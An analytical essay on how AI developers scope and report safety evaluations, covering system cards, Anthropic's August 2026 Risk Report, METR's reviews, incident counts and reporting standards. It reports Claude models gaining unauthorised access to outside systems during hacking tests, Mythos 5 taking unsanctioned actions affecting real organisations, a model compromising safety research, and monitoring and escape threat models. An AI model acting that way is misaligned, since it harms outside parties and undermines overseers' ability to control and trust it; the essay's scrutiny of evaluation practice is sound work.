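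By late 2026, major American developers were publishing reports on many more of their releases, including previews. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is a full report, and the version of Gemini 3 Pro that Google tested for dangerous capabilities was also a preview. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind promises more information than in its earlier cards. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists reports on intermediate updates such as GPT-6.1 Terra, and even on an image generator. Laws in the EU and some US states now require some of these reports.

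But a new model's card can still consist partly of references to older ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card refers readers to the *Gemini 3.5 Flash* card for more about the model's known limitations, and that card refers them to the one for Gemini 3 Flash. A business that follows both references ends up reading about a model two versions older than the one it is using.

### Results with and without safeguards

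A developer also has to choose whether to test a model before or after adding safeguards. These include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and adding filters to block what gets through. A test without safeguards estimates how much harm the model could help with if someone bypassed them or stole the model, while a test with them estimates how often they fail.

The research organisation FAR.AI argued that companies should publish test results for models both with and without safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model may look safe only because it doesn't know enough to be dangerous, and its weak safeguards would then matter once a more capable version replaced it. The researchers tested four models of the time. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured dangerous knowledge with chemistry questions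 mild enough for the models to answer. Then they rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests the model complied with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous in a comparison of knowledge alone. Comparing only compliance makes o1 look about as safe as Gemini, but an attacker who defeated both models' safeguards would learn more from o1. Bowen and colleagues did not offer the test as a formal safety assessment, and they used arbitrary thresholds to sort the models.

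They also compared what companies had published. OpenAI had reported results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had tested versions of Claude that rarely refused requests but had not reported results with safeguards. Google had reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards. DeepSeek had reported no safety tests for R1.

Those findings are now out of date. Anthropic's card for Opus 5, for example, gives results for browser attacks both with and without safeguards. Anthropic has also released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a commentary on their successors, describes the two as the same model, with extra filters on Fable. Mythos's results therefore give a rough idea of what Fable could do if someone got past those filters, but they don't show the worst case, because both versions share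 any training to refuse.

OpenAI often reports results for the model before other safeguards act. OpenAI estimates in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking* card that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with the company's harassment policy, which means about one in 2,100 would break it. Filters may stop some of those outputs before they reach a user.

For a model that people can download and run themselves, the test result without safeguards matters most. CAISI makes this point about GLM-5.2. People who run the model on their own computers can bypass its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist clever prompts.

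### Simula's analysis of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card

A company can publish a bad result but give it little prominence. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They assessed the documents and did not test the models.

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* mainly criticises how Anthropic presented results that had become worse. The UK government's AI institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research, meaning that the model worked against attempts to test its behaviour. According to the analysis, Mythos 5 also handled self-harm less well and had weaker defences against prompt injection. Anthropic included these results but put them beneath a reassuring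 headline, which the researchers call the clearest sign that it presented the model as better than the evidence shows. They found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

"Seven times" is hard to judge without the underlying rates, as are OpenAI's percentage falls in live use. The claim about prompt injection is too broad. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, quotes a test from the same card in which attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Mythos 5 and 2.09% against the earlier Opus 4.8. Mythos 5's rate was about a fifth of Opus 4.8's, though it may have done worse on other tests.

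Simula also found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some depended on internal software or on settings that the public cannot use, and others needed a lot of computing power. Simula found the same problem at other companies. It rated Anthropic above OpenAI and Google for giving more information comparing its models with competitors' and for disclosing more about contamination, which occurs when test questions get into a model's training data and inflate its score. But Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination.

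The researchers objected most specifically to a safeguard that, without explicit notice to users, reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks involved in developing leading language models. A published score is a poor guide for users who may unknowingly be getting worse performance.

Anthropic soon changed this safeguard. The *System Card* (2026) for the two models first appeared on 9 June, and its changelog records a revision two days later. Anthropic says the new version of the safeguard switches to an Opus model instead. The changelog also lists the passages about the old safeguard that the company rewrote or removed.

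### Tests that disappear between releases

A newer system card may leave out a test that appeared in an older one, often because the test has become too easy. Anthropic retired its older prompt injection benchmark for this reason, and OpenAI gives the same reason for adding difficult conversations to its standard tests of disallowed content.

A near-perfect score means different things on different tests. If a model gets one on a test of hacking skill, the developer can no longer use that test to argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous, and needs to replace it with a harder test. On a test of refusals, a near-perfect score is good news, and the test remains useful because a later model may do worse.

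If a model refuses 99% of ordinary dangerous requests and its successor refuses 95%, harmful answers have become five times as common. A developer that now tests only unusually difficult requests may miss the change, or even report an improvement. Rerunning the old test would usually take little work, because the developer already has the questions and the grading software, and the result would take up one line of the card.

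A developer can also run an older model on the new benchmark, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8, so that readers can compare the two models directly.

Readers sometimes struggle to tell whether a company has dropped a test. The Future of Life Institute listed seven sets of cyber tests from the card for Claude 4, mostly hacking puzzles grouped by type. In the summary of its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic names four cyber tests, including ExploitBench and one based on the Firefox browser. None of the four is on the Institute's list. Anthropic may still run the older tests, since a summary need not name every test. A short list of discontinued tests, with a reason for each, would remove the doubt.

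Companies also drop whole categories of risk. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs which dangers it assesses before releasing a model. It removed persuasion, a model's ability to manipulate people into harmful actions or false beliefs, and changed the rules for releasing risky models. Kahn and Nolan report that some experts praised OpenAI for being open about its process, while others were alarmed by the revised policy.

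OpenAI made the change to persuasion in a public policy, where critics could find it and object. An omission from a system card is easier to miss, because readers have to know what the previous card contained. Simula's researchers compared the new Anthropic card with four earlier ones and reported that details about contamination were missing.

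## Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report and its search for incidents

Unlike a system card, a risk report covers the danger from all of a company's models, including any that only its own staff use. Its writers therefore also have to decide which dangers to assess and up to what date.

Anthropic published its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) on 14 August, following a first report in February. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of such reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this one revealed a lot that Anthropic did not have to disclose, some of it alarming.

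### Dangers inside and outside the report

The report assesses three main dangers:

- Misalignment in high-stakes settings means that a model deliberately does serious damage against the wishes of the people responsible for it. The report lists eight ways this could happen, such as sabotaging safety research or escaping from the company's computers.
- Automated research means that AI speeds up the development of more powerful AI.
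- Chemical and biological weapons are the third danger, and Anthropic rates known weapons separately from new ones.

The list does not include cyberattacks. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's argument to be that they are not catastrophic enough on their own. He understands the argument but finds the omission odd. Cyberattacks are the danger closest to Anthropic's own incidents in 2026, all of which happened during tests of hacking skills. Those incidents affect the report's ratings only as evidence of misalignment.

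Anthropic also defines misalignment to exclude honest mistakes and sloppy code. This is reasonable, since a careless model and a hostile one need different remedies. But an agent can do great harm while pursuing an ordinary task badly, and Mowshowitz argues that most of the damage in OpenAI's recent incidents happened this way.

The misalignment assessment covers only current models, though it includes ways they could corrupt later ones. Mowshowitz would also have liked a forecast for future models, but mostly accepts the choice because the report is already so long.

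Anthropic had rewritten two of its danger thresholds since February. The one for new weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" people trying to build them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out that, according to the report, Anthropic's models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The same models might have crossed the old one. Anthropic declares both changes in the report's introduction, whereas most of the drug researchers in the COMPare study did not declare changes to their outcomes. Mowshowitz thinks the new wording describes the main danger reasonably well, but worries that Anthropic will overlook other ways a model could help people build weapons.

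### The cut-off date of 15 July

The report covers events up to 15 July, 30 days before publication. Anthropic's rules allow a gap of up to a month. A report of this size takes time to finish and check, and fixing the cutoff date by rule makes it harder for the company to choose one that flatters its results. But readers learn about the company as it was a month earlier. Mowshowitz remarks that such a gap would have seemed fine a year ago but now seems like quite a while.

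Two important disclosures fell within those 30 days. On 30 July Anthropic announced that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in three incidents, and on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported another from its own testing. Anthropic could have left both for its next report, but it cited "recent incident disclosures" about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests as its reason for raising the misalignment rating. The phrase could also cover similar incidents at OpenAI.

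A cut-off can apply to the date of an event or the date of its discovery. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside system, but Anthropic did not discover this until August or disclose it until 9 September. The incident took place before either risk report appeared, but neither report's readers could have known about it. In the VIGOR trial, the three missing heart attacks happened after the cut-off date, whereas the cut-off made no difference to the Claude incident because nobody had found it.

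### Model 2

The report also covers two models that Anthropic had not released. Model 1 is broadly similar to Claude Mythos 5. Model 2 is "somewhat more capable", and Anthropic plans to use it only internally. Including them was a good choice, because a report limited to public products would have left out the company's most capable model. It also partly addresses the complaint by Charnock and colleagues that developers say little about the models they use for their own research.

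However, Model 2 had not been through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a public release, according to The Next Web. The size of the advance also depends on the measure. On Anthropic's general index of capability, Model 2 is about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. The second measure is more relevant to the danger of automated research, but it does not follow the general trend closely, since the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, higher than Mythos 5.

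### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The report reaches this rating by dividing misalignment into three kinds: known misalignment, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour widely, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances. For each kind:

risk = probability × expected harm × share of the harm that nobody prevents

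The total risk is the sum of the three products. Anthropic then argues that various factors are small. For example, it claims that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and that widespread unknown misalignment is very unlikely because testing would probably have revealed it. Mowshowitz accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that it is useful, because nobody can measure the factors.

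Part of the argument about prevention is that a model would have to think about a catastrophic plan many times before succeeding, and Anthropic's monitoring would catch it at least once. If the monitoring had an independent 20% chance of catching each occasion, the chance of missing 20 in a row would be 0.8^20, or about 1%. But if every occasion were in records that nobody monitors, all of them would be missed, however many there were. The argument therefore depends on how much of the models' activity Anthropic monitors as well as on how good the monitoring is.

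According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a "very low" rating, and that it chose "low" to reflect uncertainty. Anthropic had mainly become less sure of its assessment, but someone who compares only the two ratings might conclude that the models had become more dangerous.

Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it review a draft of the misalignment section. The review, which took 24 minutes, described the section as candid and largely faithful, but noted that senior people had disagreed about whether to raise the rating. It also criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. As the review acknowledged, Mythos 5 is a Claude model and so not an independent judge of Claude models, but its criticisms are useful because it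 had read material that the public could not.

### Eleven months without a filter

The report's most serious disclosure is about classifiers, filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Anthropic first released models with these filters in May 2025, but according to The Next Web, the filters were inactive until April 2026 on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers.

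About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had turned off the blocking and logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, but the report acknowledges that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less sophisticated would-be weapon makers it considers.

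After discovering the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to review everything people had typed during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by Anthropic's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | not stated |
| Contractors' deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | all 62 |

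Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts, though a few conversations could have served harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The reading of the 62 is reassuring, but the sample of 30 is weaker evidence. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, finding no misuse in a random sample of 30 is compatible with misuse in about 9% of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, or around 35 of them. These transcripts deserved more attention than the others, because Anthropic admits that a person with bad intentions could probably have been hired by a vendor as a red-teamer. Reading the other 348 would have been little work compared with scanning 133 million exchanges. The whole review also depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

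The gap was open when Anthropic published its February report, which did not consider the contractors' platforms. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, explains that the change applies to known chemical and biological weapons.

In February the classifiers may have worked as described wherever they ran, but Anthropic had drawn the system boundary too narrowly. It had judged its safeguards without checking one of the places where people used the models. Few companies correct an old safety rating in public, and Anthropic deserves credit for doing so. It also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were other, similar problems.

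### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and has written its own risk report, has reviewed parts of both Anthropic reports. In its review of the February report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show it. The evidence included a small survey about how people used the model. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which made the result look slightly more reassuring. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests.

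It then reviewed two sections of the August report, on quite different terms.

| | October review | November review |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misalignment | Automated research |
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal version of the report | The internal version and extensive other non-public data |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto publication or redact any part | To redact non-public information |
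| Anthropic's rating | Low | Low |
| METR's view of the rating | Agreed | Agreed, but thought an early-warning threshold might already have been crossed |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions in response to its comments. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

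Jurkovic and colleagues also concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that appear in the internal report but not in the public one. Examples from practice can show where a monitoring system falls short of its description, so leaving them out made the monitoring look better, whatever the reason. Mythos 5 made a similar complaint in its review. Anthropic had redacted the whole of one incident that the model judged among the most informative about alignment, and the model argued that Anthropic could have given a more abstract account.

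METR had much better access for the November review. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

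METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the review, reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This reason concerns safety as well as commerce, since faster progress elsewhere is part of the danger the report assesses. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. The earlier reviewers had seen less, so they had less that Anthropic might want to keep secret.

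### A threshold at a factor of two

Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research is twice the rate of progress it had before AI assisted its researchers. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

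The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was accurate as a best guess, but it left out that the company considered it plausible that it had already passed the threshold. A reader could easily imagine a factor of 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then.

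METR's own estimate of Anthropic's recent progress depends on scope too. Scores on Anthropic's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. These figures measure all acceleration, and METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of it. Because the choice of models alone moves the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4, we can't clearly tell whether progress has passed a threshold of exactly two.

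### Three incidents, then four

The three incidents of 30 July happened in tests where Claude tries to break into practice systems. Testers normally switch off a model's safeguards against hacking for these tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but an error in the set-up had connected it to the internet.

Anthropic found the incidents by searching the transcripts of 141,006 test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Mowshowitz makes the stronger claim that the model had open access in all 141,006 runs.

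Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains why the first count was too low. The company wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had many transcripts, so it used AI agents to search them. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR, searched those transcripts and found the January incident.

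Anthropic then widened the search about 3,400-fold, to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included all the records of its Frontier Red Team, many tests unrelated to hacking, and records from training. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

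The rates in this table follow from the published counts.

| What is counted | Cases | Exposure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the first search | 3 | 141,006 runs | 1 in 47,000 |
| Runs involved in those incidents | 6 | 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| Incidents after adding the missed set | 4 | more than 141,006 runs | below 1 in 35,000 |
| Incidents among flagged transcripts | 4 | 9.2 million transcripts | 1 in 2.3 million |
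| Incidents in the wider search | 4 | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |
| Runs with unsanctioned actions in AISI's test | 9 | 43 runs | 1 in 4.8 |

The number of incidents rose by a third between the first search and the wider one, while the rate fell by a factor of about 2,600. The rate fell because of the transcripts that were added, not because Claude behaved differently. Most of them showed no sign of internet access, so they gave the model little or no opportunity to harm an outside organisation. It makes sense to search such transcripts to avoid missing incidents, but they should not be in the denominator of a rate.

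The second row of the table comes from TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026), which reports that the three incidents spanned six runs. Three is the right count of separate events, but a rate per run should use six as its numerator.

Two other choices of scope would change the result. All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. If that partner had supplied a tenth of the 141,006 runs, the rate for its tests would have been about 1 in 2,350. According to *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026), the incidents involved four models, including an internal research model and an early version of Opus 4.6. A count limited to publicly released versions would exclude at least those two.

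In a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, members of the US Congress asked Anthropic what period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered. They also asked whether it could now confirm that the three incidents were the only ones, but there were others.

### How much a clean search can show

The wider search is much better evidence than the first, but it does not prove that there were only four incidents. It found all four known cases, which is a useful check on how much it misses. If a search finds each incident independently with probability r, it finds all four with probability r^4, which equals 0.05 when r is about 0.47. A search that misses half of all incidents would therefore still have about a 6% chance of finding these four. The check is weaker still if Anthropic designed the search with the known incidents in mind.

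Anthropic also limited its claim by severity, saying that the search found no other cases of "similar or worse severity". *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports more broadly that the search found no additional cases. Milder cases may exist, and readers would need to know Anthropic's severity threshold to guess how many.

Muncaster also describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents left about 18,000 posts on a little-known German wiki. Independent researchers pieced together and published what had happened, and OpenAI confirmed it. The company said that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting misalignment that appears in training, testing or use. Anthropic could therefore have stopped at three incidents without breaking any agreed rule, and with little risk that anyone outside would find the fourth. It searched further, published the result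 and notified the affected parties.

### The UK institute's test

AISI's incident is not among the four counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the test, in which AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, again without the usual safeguards. This time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, which was their standard practice then but no longer is. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

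The rate of 9 in 43 is about 4,900 times the rate of 6 in 141,006. Part of the difference must arise because AISI's runs all had internet access, whereas Anthropic's first search covered runs in which Claude could have obtained it, and in many of them Claude may never have tried. The definitions also differ, since an "unsanctioned action" need not involve access to somebody else's system. Because AISI's sample has only 43 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its rate is wide, from about 11% to 35%. The rate also covers only Mythos 5 on this challenge, so it does not show that Claude misbehaves in a fifth of all hacking tests.

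Adding AISI's test to Anthropic's count raises the number of incidents only from four to five, but it adds nine affected runs. Anthropic's incidents involved at least seven runs, six from the first search and at least one from January, so the total rises to at least 16.

Anthropic disclosed the exclusion in September, promised to assess AISI's transcripts separately, and published that assessment on 23 October. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the access in the first three incidents to a misconfiguration and notes that AISI had granted access deliberately. This difference in cause matters to an engineer who wants to prevent another misconfiguration, but much less to someone asking how Claude behaves when it can reach real systems. AISI's runs are among the best evidence available on that question.

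The distinction also affects whether the incidents count as misalignment. In the January incident, the model stated that it believed the outside system was part of the exercise, and it had repeatedly tried to give up the task before it looked elsewhere. If it did believe this, the case is close to the honest mistakes that the Risk Report's definition excludes. Anthropic at first took a similar view of its incidents in general. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's complaint that the company told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later retreated from this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

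By 31 August the company was attributing the incidents to poor operational security and to two alignment problems it had described in earlier system cards: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. This view makes the incidents direct evidence for the misalignment rating, whereas on the first view they had little bearing on it. AISI's nine runs are the strongest evidence, because no error in the set-up had connected the model to the internet.

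## Standards and preregistration proposals for AI evaluation reports

After the incidents had happened, Anthropic had to decide which ones to count, and it had no agreed rule to follow. Researchers have since proposed ways for developers to settle such questions earlier, or at least show readers how they settled them. Some proposals list facts that every report should state, and others ask developers to file a plan before they run a test.

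### Grading reports on chemical and biological tests

Staff of METR, GovAI (a research organisation) and SecureBio (which tests AI models for biological dangers) helped write the standard *STREAM (ChemBio)*. The team consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version of the standard covers benchmarks, but not red-teaming or experiments with human volunteers.

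The standard has 28 criteria. They cover the threat a test relates to, how the testers built and graded it, how they got the best performance out of the model, the results, the comparison with human experts, and the conclusions. A report earns half a point on a criterion for giving a stated minimum of information, and a full point for also giving most of the further details listed. Graders score the conclusions once per report and everything else separately for each benchmark. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to any one benchmark.

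Several criteria concern scope.

| Choice | What a report must state for a full point |
|---|---|
| Test items | How many the developer used and, if it left some out, how it chose the rest |
| Answer format | The format, and any change to the method that the test's designers recommend |
| Model version | Whether the tested version is the released one and, if not, how their abilities differ |
| Safeguards | Which were active, and how hard the testers tried to get round them |
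| Number of runs | How many runs the figures cover, with a measure of uncertainty |
| Other conditions | Results with, for example, different tools or safeguards, or a reason for not testing them |

In an invented example from the standard, a model scores 47.3% in the standard set-up but 63.7% with extra scaffolding, more computing resources and the best of five answers. In another of its examples, human experts average 62%. A developer that published only one of the model's scores could therefore make the model look much worse than the experts or slightly better.

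The choice that flatters a model is not always obvious. STREAM notes that on two chemical and biological tests, the version of OpenAI's o1 with safeguards scored higher than the version without them, though one would expect a model to show more dangerous knowledge without its safeguards.

The grades measure only how well a developer describes its tests, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the report describes it fully. A developer loses no points for leaving out a benchmark it ran, because graders score only the benchmarks that appear in the report. Under the standard, developers should also report any other important evidence behind the conclusion, but graders cannot notice that a test is missing if they have never heard of it.

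### Results that would have changed the conclusion

One criterion, similar to drug trial registration, requires the report to include what evidence would have significantly changed its conclusion about the model's danger. For a full point, the report must also include whether the developer registered this interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party.

In the standard's example, before testing begins, a developer tells the British and American government institutes that it will raise its risk rating if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks. Another is that attackers get past the safeguards at least 40% of the time. If three conditions then hold, the developer may still decide to require four, but it must disclose the change.

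A developer can earn the criterion's full point by stating that it did not register anything. This is consistent with a reporting standard, and an admission is more useful to readers than silence. But a high score would not show that the developer had committed to anything in advance.

### Scores of three reports from 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, graded reports on three leading models from spring 2025. All three researchers had helped write the standard. They sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams for comment before finalising them.

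| Model | Benchmark | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory procedures | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported benchmark | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported benchmarks | 5 of 19 |

Between them, the reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria and fully met eight. A company could therefore improve its score considerably by copying its competitors' best practices. No report even partly met the other seven criteria, which include giving a sample question and saying what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic had published a threshold for each benchmark but had not explained how the results would combine to change its overall rating.

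The scores may be too high to represent the industry as a whole, because Reed and colleagues chose reports that were already among the most detailed. They may also be lower than current reports would score, because all three reports came out before the standard did and the researchers' impression was that reporting was becoming more detailed.

One of their examples shows how missing information can mislead. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which helped create the test, later ran both models in a harder format that required them to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have concluded that the newer model was no better at virology. OpenAI did not conceal anything, since it had stated the format and SecureBio had not yet published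 its recommended method. But OpenAI did not warn readers that the easier format might hide a difference between the models.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores for the six tests, the model scored higher than the experts on three and possibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who took one of the tests in a harder format.

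### Vaccaro's preregistration template

Even a report that meets every criterion shows only what the developer did in the end, and the developer may have tried many other things first. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Michelle Vaccaro of MIT proposes a form for researchers to fill in before they collect data. She writes mainly about experiments in which AI models replace human participants, for instance in economic games, but safety testers face many of the same choices.

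The researcher must fix:

- the exact version of each model, its settings, and its limits on time and length
- every prompt, word for word
- the main outcome, the statistical test and the result that will count as support
- what to do with refusals and unreadable answers
- the version and instructions of any AI model that grades the answers
- every model and prompt in any check of whether the result holds more widely, with a promise to report them all.

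The grading method belongs on this list because findings can depend on whether an AI judge or a keyword search scores the answers, as they did in Gringras's experiment.

The form also includes a question about how many prompts and models the researcher tried during development. Someone who tries 15 prompts is more likely to get the expected pattern by luck than someone who tries one, and readers can allow for this if they know how many prompts were tried.

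Vaccaro argues that the danger of selection depends on how many reasonable choices a researcher has and how much each attempt costs. Psychologists have many choices, but they must recruit and pay new participants for each attempt. An ordinary AI benchmark is cheap to rerun, but its questions and scoring are fixed. Experiments with AI agents are cheap to rerun and give researchers many choices.

She illustrates this with anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. Someone asked whether a river is longer than 500 km will usually guess a lower figure than someone asked whether it is longer than 5,000 km. Vaccaro looked for the same effect in nine language models. She combined them with three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers:

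9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications

She calculated an index for each one that is zero if the anchor has no effect and positive if it pulls the estimate towards it. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero, where the anchor pushed estimates away, to above 1. A researcher could therefore report a human-like effect, no effect or a reversed one, and defend the set-up in each case.

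The same researcher could even make the result look well tested by reporting three models that all showed the effect. There are 84 ways to choose three models from nine. Vaccaro quotes economists who estimate that one such experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. At that rate, all 2,430 would cost $2,430 and take about 20 hours.

The simulation shows that selection is possible, but the range exaggerates how contradictory the evidence is. The highest and lowest of 2,430 noisy figures will be far apart even if most of them agree. Each specification also uses only one question, and anchors may have a real effect on some questions and none on others. The share of specifications on each side of zero would be more informative than the extremes. Vaccaro calls the exercise illustrative and draws no conclusion about whether language models are prone to anchoring.

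Vaccaro argues that researchers can register a range of set-ups and a rule for combining them, such as a specification curve. This is her reply to the objection that any single registered set-up is an arbitrary choice among thousands. She thinks publishing the code is not enough, because it reproduces only the set-up that the researcher kept.

### Audit cards and Evaluation Cards

Staufer and colleagues designed audit cards for evaluators to fill in by hand, either as a separate document or as part of a system card. Evaluators describe who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

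Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, instead built software that gathers results already in public and marks what is missing. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, made a separate proposal for short evaluation summaries.)

| Part of the scope | Audit cards | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|
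| System boundary | Model alone or with a scaffold; access with or without safeguards | Some test settings, if the source published them |
| Time window | Time available, events that make the findings obsolete, and plans to repeat the test | Whether the model or benchmark is still current, if its developer says so |
| Deployment slice | The context of use that the test concerns | The benchmark's intended uses |
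| Evaluation subset | No specific entry among the six features | The exact benchmark, section and metric behind each score |

Audit cards would give more detail about the system and state how long the findings remain valid. An evaluator might write that the results expire if the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools. Such conditions would help because internal updates and changing safeguards can make a system card out of date.

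Evaluation Cards are better at showing which test items were chosen. If someone writes that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, the software traces the figure to the advanced section of one version, MATH-500. A reader can then see that the score covers only part of the benchmark.

Ghosh and colleagues also used the software to examine current practice, and found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. In 180 cases where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside evaluators supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers supplied none.

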